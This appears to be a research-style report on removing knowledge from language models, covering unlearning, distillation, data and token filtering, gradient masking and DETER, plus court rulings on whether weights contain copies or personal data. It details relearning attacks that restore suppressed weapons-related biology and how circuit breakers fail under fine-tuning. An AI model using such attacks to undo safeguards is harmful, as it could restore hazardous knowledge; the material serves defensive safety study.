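They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. Its outputs matched closely too, but it learned Korean only about as fast as the model it had copied. The bilingual model's head start must therefore have come from its old weights. This is probably the clearest evidence that correct outputs don't show that knowledge has been removed, because it controls for how fast a model without the knowledge would learn. An outside auditor could rarely repeat the comparison, since it requires a similar model trained without the data.

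### When hiding the knowledge may be enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removal. A user who can only send questions to a model on the developer's servers can't retrain it or shift its activations, so the developer only has to prevent any question from drawing out the answer. The developer can also add other safeguards. Goel and colleagues used their probes to make an RMU model decline questions on which traces of the forget set remained. This raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered a measure of general usefulness from 0.51 to 0.49.

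However, hidden knowledge can leak even when users can't access the weights. Wang and colleagues obtained their paraphrased answers without such access. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. Yoon and colleagues warn that a company could screen out training data about the forgotten subject but would struggle to spot harmless questions that share only its wording.

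The company may even reverse the unlearning by accident. Ataee and Triantafillou cite a study in which storing the weights in fewer bits restored supposedly unlearned knowledge, and Xiao and colleagues cite one in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks did the same. Companies often make both changes after training, so they would need to retest after each one.

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a relearning test and keep the resulting model. Hiding knowledge then only delays its recovery, perhaps briefly. In Marsh's case, hiding the knowledge also doesn't meet the never-stored standard for any observer who has the weights.

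### Training a fresh model on the outputs

The experiment with random starting weights suggests that distilling a model after unlearning could remove knowledge more durably. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to copy the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher's outputs no longer show the unwanted knowledge, a student that starts from random weights has little opportunity to acquire it.

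Lee and colleagues used three methods to unlearn Korean from the bilingual model: gradient difference, RMU, and one that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. They then distilled each unlearned model into a new, untrained student model. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained without Korean.

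The approach worked less well when the unlearning was less selective. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to keep, and 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division. The uncertainty method left 80 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. The student of the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the student of the uncertainty-method model, but better than its own teacher.

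Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a version called UNDO. It starts the student from a mixture of the unlearned model's weights and random noise:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × noise

The developer chooses α and β. With a larger α, less of the old model remains and the student needs more training to recover its useful abilities. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, and reportedly took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation.

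That saving may be smaller in practice. The comparison counts training steps, but each step of distillation also requires the teacher's predictions. With a teacher of the same size, this adds roughly a third to the computation, which would bring the total to between 80 and 107 per cent. The saving in sorting data is clearer, because UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas a developer who filters has to check all of it.

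The evidence from larger models is weaker. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied a milder version of UNDO to a Gemma model with about 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by almost 5 per cent, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, using only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

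These experiments each removed a language, a skill or a field of knowledge, not one person's data. To remove Marsh's diagnosis this way, the developer would first have to stop the teacher from revealing it in any of the text used for distillation, including answers to reworded questions. The student would still depend slightly on her page, because it helped to shape the teacher, so distillation isn't exact unlearning. Its advantage is that the student doesn't start from the old weights, unless the developer saves computation by mixing some of them back in.

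## Song lyrics in GPT-4 and the law on information held in weights

If the law treats a model's weights as containing a text or a person's data, the developer may have to remove that material from the model as well as from its files. Otherwise, deleting the files and controlling the model's answers may be enough. One of the first courts to examine in detail whether weights contain such material was hearing a dispute over nine German songs.

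### Nine songs and a few simple prompts

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of songs including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Rolf Zuckowski's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz notes on his blog TechnoLlama that OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. The parties disagreed about whether the finished models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, still contained them.

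GEMA switched off web search so ChatGPT couldn't look up the lyrics, then asked questions such as "What is the chorus?" It put some questions to standard ChatGPT and others to custom versions set up to act as a lyrics expert. The answers were short. One contained 25 consecutive words of the song "36 Grad", and another had the first three verses of "Über den Wolken", a little over 70 words. For some songs, ChatGPT produced as few as 15 correct words, along with invented ones.

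The court concluded that the songs were too long and complex for the matches to be coincidences. A rough calculation supports this even for the shortest outputs. At three bits per token, as in everyday prose, and one token per word, 15 words carry 45 bits. A model that had never seen the song would produce them about once in 35 trillion attempts. Lyrics are more repetitive than prose, so a chance match is probably more likely than this, but still very unlikely.

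However, a 15-word output is evidence only that the model contains those 15 words. According to a translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that the models had absorbed the lyrics in their entirety, which the shorter outputs don't show. The rest of the lyrics may well be in the models, since Cooper and colleagues recovered far more of *Beloved* from a Llama model with longer prompts. The case didn't depend on whether the models held the full lyrics, because copyright also protects parts of a work.

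### Why the court treated the weights as a copy

On 11 November 2025 the court ruled that the models themselves contained reproductions of the lyrics. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court required that the work be physically fixed and that people be able to perceive it, at least indirectly. It found the lyrics fixed because the models could reproduce them, and perceptible because a user could call them up through the chat window.

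OpenAI argued that its models don't store texts, and that their weights only reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. It added that a model strings together likely words, so the same prompt doesn't always get the same answer. The court considered the details of how memorisation works irrelevant, as long as someone could get the lyrics back out. It could therefore find that the models contained the lyrics without anyone locating them among the weights.

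Guadamuz points out that courts have already applied the reproduction right to compressed files and thumbnails, so applying it to weights extends the law only slightly. He dislikes the word "storage" for what a model does and would judge a developer only by its model's outputs.

### The rejected defences

OpenAI relied mainly on the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. This exception lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has opted out. The court accepted that it covers the copies a developer makes to assemble its training data. The exception also allows a model's weights to take in abstract information, such as rules of grammar and common terms, but the court considered that memorising whole lyrics goes beyond analysis.

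Meese reads the ruling as placing the whole training phase outside the exception. Guadamuz thinks the ruling excludes only memorisation, and his reading fits the passage on abstract information better. But the court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current techniques, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Guadamuz objects that models don't memorise everything. Cooper and colleagues' results, which varied greatly between books, support him. But a developer may not know which texts its model will memorise until training is finished, and by then the developer has already made the copy.

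The court also rejected the idea that songwriters had silently consented, because they could not have expected this use of their work. Finally, OpenAI argued that users are responsible for what they ask ChatGPT to write. The court answered that OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, and that GEMA's prompts were simple. It left open whether the result would differ if a user deliberately provoked an infringing answer.

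### The order and the appeal

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in its models and in their answers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose how far it used the lyrics and what it earned from them. GEMA lost only one claim, that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

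OpenAI can fairly easily stop ChatGPT from reciting the lyrics. When Guadamuz asked it for "Über den Wolken" after the ruling, it declined on copyright grounds. But a model can refuse to recite a song that is still in its weights. To comply with the part of the order that covers the weights, OpenAI would have to make the models unlearn the songs, retrain the models without them, or perhaps stop offering the models in Germany. GEMA could hardly check whether unlearning had worked, because it can send prompts but can't run a relearning test without the weights.

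The ruling is not final. OpenAI has decided to appeal, and the appeal is likely to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result for Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model. The photo agency Getty Images had argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, a term British law uses for articles, such as bootleg records, that people may not import or sell.

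The judge accepted that a copy can be electronic, and that a memory chip can be an infringing copy while it holds one. But an article that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy, and the judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. According to the expert evidence, the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights only 3.44 gigabytes, which works out to fewer than six bits for each of five billion images.

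This comparison proves that the model can't contain all its training images, but it could still contain some of them. Llama 3.1 70B is also far too small to hold its training text, yet it can reproduce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book. The judge accepted that image models can also memorise content, such as a watermark that appears on a great many pictures. But Getty had neither alleged nor proved that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its photographs.

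The evidence mostly supports Taylor Wessing's view that the two courts reasoned in comparable ways and reached different results mainly because of what the claimants could prove. GEMA could show outputs that matched its songs, and without them it would presumably have lost in Munich as well. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* instead presents the two rulings as directly contradictory.

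However, the two courts may differ on the law. The Munich court asked whether anyone could get the work out of the model, whatever form it took inside, while the London judge asked whether the model had ever stored a copy. If Getty had shown Stable Diffusion producing one of its photographs almost exactly, that would probably have been enough in Munich, but a British court would still have to decide whether weights "store" a picture they can generate.

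In June 2025, a federal judge in California considered similar evidence for a different purpose, in a case that the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors had brought against Meta. The judge treated reproduced text as evidence of harm to book sales, one of the factors in the American defence of fair use, and did not examine whether Llama's weights were copies. The authors' expert could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks out of any model. Cooper and colleagues later extracted almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* either, but the result would have been very different for *Harry Potter*.

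### Suno and the EU Court of Justice

The Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court found Suno had infringed copyright in four ways: copying songs for training in the United States, memorisation in the model in Germany, offering that model to the public, and the model's outputs. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting round its download restrictions. The court banned outputs that closely imitate six well-known songs (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*), and Suno must pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*).

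The court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which loses some detail but still counts as a copy. The comparison is a good answer to the argument that an imperfect, encoded version can't be a copy. It is less helpful on removal, because deleting a JPEG usually removes a single picture, and the weights contain no separate file for each song.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for all member states, but its first case on generative AI may not do so. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its articles in training the Gemini chatbot and in the chatbot's answers. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

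On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice to the judges is independent and non-binding, recommended that they not answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google trained on these articles and concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publisher's right covers. If the judges agree, their ruling will probably not decide whether weights can contain a copy, although the Munich court had said this case would clarify the EU rules.

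Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses training anyway. He accepts that it involves reproducing works but considers it generally lawful under the text and data mining exception, though he calls some of these views provisional. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, highlights two limits. Developers may not collect texts from obvious pirate sites, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file containing a website's instructions to crawlers, as a way to opt out. The Munich court had considered it crude because it applies to parts of a website and can't single out a song.

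Szpunar's view is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's, but a rule that training is generally lawful may still allow an exception where a model memorises a work. The Court of Justice has not set a date for its judgment.

### Whether weights contain personal data

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, so it can't help Elena Marsh keep her diagnosis out of a model. The GDPR does protect such facts if the model contains personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority and its Danish counterpart have argued that language models don't contain any. In Staufer's summary of their view, the weights hold only statistical relationships between tokens. If they are right, Marsh could ask a developer to delete her page from its training files, or complain about an answer that names her, but she couldn't require it to change the weights.

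The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 instead requires a case-by-case assessment. A developer has to examine whether someone could extract personal data from its model by means they are reasonably likely to use. In a passage that Graßhoff and colleagues quote, the EDPB warns that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

Hamburg's view resembles OpenAI's argument about patterns in the lyrics case, while the EDPB, like the Munich court, asks what people can get out of the model. The EDPB's test fits the experiments on memorisation better. Hamburg is right that the weights hold no separate record of Marsh, but statistical relationships in them can still reveal her diagnosis if they make "epilepsy" a very likely word after her name.

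The test is also harder to apply, because further training can recover a diagnosis that no prompt can. The same model might pass while it stays on the developer's servers and fail once the developer publishes its weights.

### Erasing or correcting data in a model

Graßhoff and colleagues argue that a developer who receives a request must examine the model itself, because the training data is a poor guide to what the model contains. The model may have learned nothing from Marsh's page. It may also generate a false claim about her that appeared on no page, for example that she has diabetes. Article 16 of the GDPR gives her a right to have false data corrected, but in this case there is no document to correct or delete.

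France's regulator, the CNIL, accepts that developers generally can't identify a particular person in a model today. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse a request if it can show that it can't identify the person. Graßhoff and colleagues call this a potentially dangerous loophole, with good reason, because the harder a model was to search, the less its developer would have to do. But requiring every developer to search may expose other people's data, since the probes used to find Marsh's data may bring out theirs too.

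If the developer does find her diagnosis, other laws may complicate removing it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep an appropriate level of accuracy, which unlearning can reduce. Unlearning can also expose the deleted data, because someone with access to the model before and after the deletion can compare its answers. Filtering the outputs avoids both problems but leaves the data in the model, and the CNIL treats it as a fallback when other measures would be disproportionate.

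The developer's duties towards other copies of the model depend on how it distributed them:

- **Hosted service.** If the developer runs the only copy, it needs to update only that one.
- **Known recipients.** If it has supplied the model to other companies, it must tell them about the request, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL expects it to send them the corrected version and, if necessary, to require them by contract to use it.
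- **Public release.** If anyone can download the model, the developer has the same duty to inform others as for any data it has made public. For a model family like Llama, with more than a billion downloads, it can't reach most of them. This duty covers erasure but not correction.

### What each remedy reaches

The largest copyright settlement with an AI developer so far does not require any change to model weights. On 20 July 2026 a federal judge in California gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion agreement with book authors, which pays about $3,000 per work. The terms, set out in the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), require Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them.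 The authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying, but they can still sue over what its models output.

Anthropic stated that no part of either collection was in the training data of its commercially released models. If so, those models retain nothing from the files after the files are destroyed, but the statement doesn't cover models that Anthropic never released. The commercial models can also contain text from books in other sources. Researchers extracted *1984* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which must have learned it from other copies if Anthropic's statement is true.

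The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, the face embeddings it had computed without consent, and the models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC obtained similar orders against Weight Watchers in 2022, over data from children, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops.

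| Remedy | Training files | Weights | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | Anthropic destroys the pirated files | No change | No change |
| GEMA v OpenAI | No change | OpenAI must stop reproducing nine lyrics in its models | OpenAI must stop reproducing them here too |
| FTC order against Everalbum | Everalbum deletes the photos from deactivated accounts | Everalbum deletes the models | The models no longer exist |
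| Output filter | No change | No change | Software blocks some answers |

A deletion order avoids the difficulty of locating a person's data in the weights by requiring the company to delete all the weights. This was reasonable for Everalbum's models, which served one purpose and were trained on data the company had no right to use that way. Deleting a general language model would also destroy what it learned from billions of lawfully used pages, and replacing a large one could cost tens of millions of dollars.

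Courts and regulators may still consider ordering a developer to destroy a model. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, The New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. Opinion 28/2024 lists erasing the model among the measures a European regulator can order after unlawful training. If the developer has already published the weights, though, it could delete only its own copy.

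## Models trained without selected knowledge

A developer can also use data filtering, which removes chosen documents or words from the training data before training starts. This produces the model that later retraining would have produced, without training twice. The weights hold nothing learned from the removed text, so a relearning test has no hidden knowledge to uncover. But the developer has to decide in advance what to leave out, find it among hundreds of millions of documents, and accept losing whatever else the filter removes by mistake.

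### Filtering documents by subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used WMDP's biology questions and the research papers behind them as a proxy for that knowledge. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked questions.

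Their filter has two stages:

1. Software searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the subject. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92 per cent of the web documents passed at this point.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to concern the subject. Documents that score above a threshold are dropped.

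A simple text search first selects about one document in twelve for the slower classifier to process. The filter added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training. About two thirds of that was used to run existing language models that wrote and labelled examples for the classifier. The percentage would be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, because the amount of filtering would be the same.

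In the main experiments, the researchers often skipped the classifier to avoid missing anything. Their strong filter dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the web documents and 9.36 per cent of those in the final stage. Their weak filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, which removed 4.96 per cent of the documents there.

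Much of the removed text was probably harmless. Another version dropped only documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be on the subject, which removed 0.94 per cent of the web documents. About eight out of nine documents that the strong filter discarded would have passed this weaker one. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly on two kinds of test about the unwanted subject and on a general knowledge test. Guessing gives 25 per cent on each.

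| Training data | Subject questions, options shown | Subject questions, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

When the options were hidden, the software compared the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. The filtered models then did no better, or hardly better, than guessing. When the options were shown, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that lead may come from test-taking skill. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other models scored at least 50 per cent without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, but there may be subtler clues in the remaining questions.

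### Ten thousand steps of retraining

To see whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the researchers trained the filtered models further on 24,453 papers about the subject. After two passes through the papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total, the filtered models had still not caught up with the unfiltered one. This is a demanding test because the papers included some of the sources for WMDP's questions.

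Earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes text about the unwanted subject, much as RMU does. It soon failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the subject, as one would expect if they had no knowledge of it to recover.

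The attack ran for 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent, so someone able to run 10,000 steps could easily run more. The researchers suggest that suitable text may be harder to obtain than the processors, since producing the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000. That difficulty depends on the subject, because an attacker who wanted to restore a model's knowledge of medicine could download millions of papers for free.

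The models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the original WMDP biology questions correctly, and they did not train the models for conversation. A much more capable model might learn the subject from fewer papers, or infer more of it from the general biology that a filter leaves in.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. The researchers tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. They suspect this is because a model needs precise information from a small set of documents to answer a technical question, but can produce an insult from material found almost anywhere.

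### Missing knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of research papers. They asked each question first on its own, so that the model had to rely on its weights, and then with the paper's summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, because they had learned to read scientific English and pick out an answer. The filter was not designed to remove that skill.

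Filtering a model's training data doesn't remove information from the web or document collections that an assistant can search. Suppose a developer leaves every mention of Elena Marsh out of the training data, and the clinic then connects the model to its patient notes. The model can still include her diagnosis in an answer once the search software retrieves the note. The filtering also has no effect on the clinic's vector index or the assistant's memory.

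The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model, so the model may add little. This is reasonable if the model only repeats what it reads, but less reassuring if it can combine many papers and explain them to a beginner.

Circuit breaking worked better here, because it interferes with how a model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even with the summary in the prompt. But when the researchers retrained a model on the subject and then supplied the summaries, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

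A filtered model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage for a developer that keeps its weights private. The developer could run one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a restricted library only for approved users, such as vaccine researchers. It could then close the library to a user by changing that user's access rights.

### Hiding words instead of whole documents

Dropping whole documents wastes a lot of text and misses short passages in documents about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, trying to keep models ignorant of medicine while letting them learn biology, a closely related subject. Their classifier found at least one medical token in about 77 per cent of the web documents. A document-level classifier marked 18 per cent of the documents as medical, but only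 about half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

The marked tokens were treated in two ways, loss masking and removal. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical word as part of the context but is not trained to predict it. With removal, the word is also replaced with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. In "The patient, a retired teacher, was given an anticonvulsant", removal would hide the last word and perhaps a few others, and leave the rest as ordinary English.

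Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much filtering slowed the learning of medicine. They compared the computation used to train a filtered model with the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest models, the unfiltered model would need one 7,000th as much computation when the filter removed tokens, and about one 30th as much when it removed documents.

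These ratios correspond to much smaller changes in loss, because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56 per cent higher, and a 30-fold slowdown about 19 per cent higher. The 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extrapolation. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so computation grew with the square of model size, and the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. To reach 7,000, the researchers would have had to extend the trend line to models smaller than any in the series.

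The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard the knowledge is to restore. When Rathi and Radford retrained the largest models on medical papers, a model with token removal needed about nine times as many tokens to match the unfiltered model as one with document filtering did. That advantage is far smaller than the gap between the two methods' slowdowns, 7,000-fold and 30-fold, suggests. An unfiltered model treated with RMU needed the fewest tokens, about a thirteenth as many as the model with token removal.

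Filtering has to start early to have its full effect. Delaying it until 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. The researchers also deliberately reversed some of the classifier's labels, and found that even a small rise in its error rate noticeably weakened the filter. Marking more tokens as medical partly compensated for these errors. It also removed more harmless text, but larger models were better at learning the harmless subjects from what remained.

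In this experiment, models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions at about twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing many other requests. One might have expected a model that lacks medical knowledge to be worse at recognising such questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would explain why they did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, a weakness that could be a problem for a developer who wants the model to refuse some medical questions and answer others.

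### Confining a subject to weights that can be zeroed

A filter can remove only what its labels identify. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed from an earlier method called gradient routing, is meant to cope with labels that are incomplete. The developer reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the unwanted subject, then trains on all the data, following a different rule for each group of documents:

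- **Labelled as the unwanted subject.** The model reads the text normally, but the software sets the gradients for all other weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
- **Labelled as safe.** The software switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- **Unlabelled.** All the weights take part, and all of them can change.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. If the method has worked, this removes the model's knowledge of the unwanted subject, and the rest of the model still functions.

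The method should have an advantage over filtering when documents are unlabelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, an unlabelled document on the unwanted subject tends to change them more than it changes the other weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove.

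They then withheld the labels from some of the Spanish text, including 20 per cent of it, or 144 million tokens, in one run. After the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let in all of it. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models were tiny.

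Ordinary filtering would be better than masking if the labels were perfect. Masking left the model slightly worse at English, and it came close to a perfect filter at removing Spanish but did not match it. But when only 1 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, masking gave a better trade-off between losing Spanish and keeping English.

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Their labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigns one subject to a whole article, so an article about a chemist or a nature reserve may contain unlabelled biology. Masking removed more biology than either a filter that dropped only biology articles or a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. It also did less damage to the model's knowledge of those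 neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did. But the model learned general knowledge more slowly, a loss equivalent to about 6 per cent of its training computation.

A single training run also gives the developer two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. The developer could keep the full version for approved users and release the other. The reserved weights resemble a detachable adapter or a FlexOlmo expert, but the developer trains them together with the rest of the model.

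Because the weights are trained jointly, zeroing the reserved ones isn't exact unlearning. When the model trains on an unlabelled document, the reserved weights affect its predictions and therefore the gradients for all the other weights. A labelled biology article can influence the remaining weights indirectly, by changing the reserved ones. The effect may be far too small to restore any knowledge of biology, but the finished model still depends on the article, and a court or regulator that asked would have to be told so.

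### Training against a subject

Filtering keeps a model from learning a subject during its original training, but later training can still teach it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to slow that later learning. They first filtered out the most medical documents, up to 20 per cent of all training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical part of the removed text, which raised the model's loss on it. These extra steps added about 2 per cent to the computation.

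Ordinary training steps between the gradient ascent steps can repair much of the damage that gradient ascent does to other subjects. The researchers measured resistance to relearning by training each model on biomedical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Model size, in weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
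|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. The model's predictions worsened only slightly on general text but more on biology, which is understandable because medicine depends on biology.

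A high loss before retraining doesn't explain the resistance. After RMU, the largest model was also very bad at predicting PubMed articles, yet it recovered almost as quickly as the model that had only been filtered. Resistance also depended on how the training software handled its running averages of past gradients, which it uses to decide how far to move each weight. When the ordinary and suppressing steps shared these averages, medicine seemed far more thoroughly suppressed, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of retraining. Glarou and Jaggi had to keep the averages separate to get lasting resistance without severely damaging the model's knowledge of biology.

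The result is promising but limited. Even 2.09 million tokens of retraining is only about 50 steps, which is trivial for an attacker. The advantage also depends on the test. After retraining on about 16 million tokens, the largest DETER model still scored lower on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no lower than the token-filtered one. The experiments have not yet combined DETER with token filtering, which would be an obvious next step.

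DETER is also unsuitable for material that a developer has no right to use. It trains on the removed documents to push the model away from them, so the finished weights depend on them. That may be acceptable for hazardous science, but it would hardly address the objection of a patient or songwriter who didn't want their text used in training, because the developer would still be training on it.

### Why the retraining figures differ so widely

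The results of these studies seem to conflict on how long the effects of filtering last, though the experiments differ in almost every respect. In the DETER experiments, a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after about 0.1 million tokens. The filtered models in the masking study caught up after 85 to 92 million, and those in Deep Ignorance had not caught up after 305 million.

| | DETER | Masking study | Deep Ignorance |
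|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, in weights | 1.03 billion | 254 million | 6.9 billion |
| Missing subject | Medicine | Biology | Weapons-related biology |
| Original training text | Educational web pages | Wikipedia | Web pages, then more science |
| Text used for retraining | PubMed articles | Wikipedia, half of it biology | Papers on the subject |
| Meaning of "caught up" | Same loss on PubMed articles | Same loss on Wikipedia biology | Same score on questions |
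| Subject tokens per step | 41,000 | 260,000 | 33,000 |
| Tokens needed after filtering | 0.10 million | 85 to 92 million | More than 305 million |

Model size can't explain the difference between the first two. Glarou and Jaggi also tested a model with 224 million weights, nearly the same size as the one in the masking study, and it caught up after 0.12 million tokens. The gap is still at least 700-fold. The difference between medicine and biology is also unlikely to explain a gap that large.

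The use of loss on PubMed articles as the measure explains more of the result. Both the filtered and unfiltered DETER models had trained on educational web pages, not PubMed articles as such, and their losses on those articles initially differed by only about 0.2. A filtered model can close a gap that small by learning how research papers are written, including their standard headings, statistical phrases and citations. It had little chance to learn medicine from 0.1 million tokens, which is about 75,000 words, or roughly the length of a novel.

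Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this, because their filtered models caught up in predicting the text of medical papers but still lacked the medical knowledge. When filtered models with up to 521 million weights had caught up on PubMed articles, they were no better at answering medical questions than before retraining. In the largest of these models, the loss on the correct answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before retraining and 1.54 higher afterwards.

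This shortcut was not available in the masking study. The models were tested on Wikipedia and had already learned its style in training, so they had to learn the biology. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles (3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion). A model that needs 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up needs about two thirds as much text as the basic filter removed, which looks much more like learning the subject from scratch.

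The retraining setup also matters. Each step in the masking study used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than twice what the filtered DETER model needed in total, so the study could not have recorded a figure as low as 0.1 million. The results for RMU roughly show how much the test conditions contribute. Undoing RMU took 13 million tokens in the masking study and 0.17 million in the DETER experiments at a similar model size, a 76-fold difference. Glarou and Jaggi had applied RMU to an already filtered model, which should if anything have made it harder to undo. A large part of the gap is therefore unrelated to filtering.

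In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues used the most demanding measure, since a model has to learn particular facts to answer questions about them, but their attack may have been weaker. Retraining depends heavily on the learning rate, or step size. Glarou and Jaggi tried several rates for each model and reported the fastest recovery, as Rathi and Radford did. O'Brien and colleagues report a single rate of 0.00002. For models trained with the same kind of optimiser, the best rates in the other two studies were 15 to 50 times higher. Larger models generally need lower rates, so this difference doesn't prove that the attack was too weak. O'Brien and colleagues say that they tuned it as well as they could, and that a different attack might still succeed sooner.

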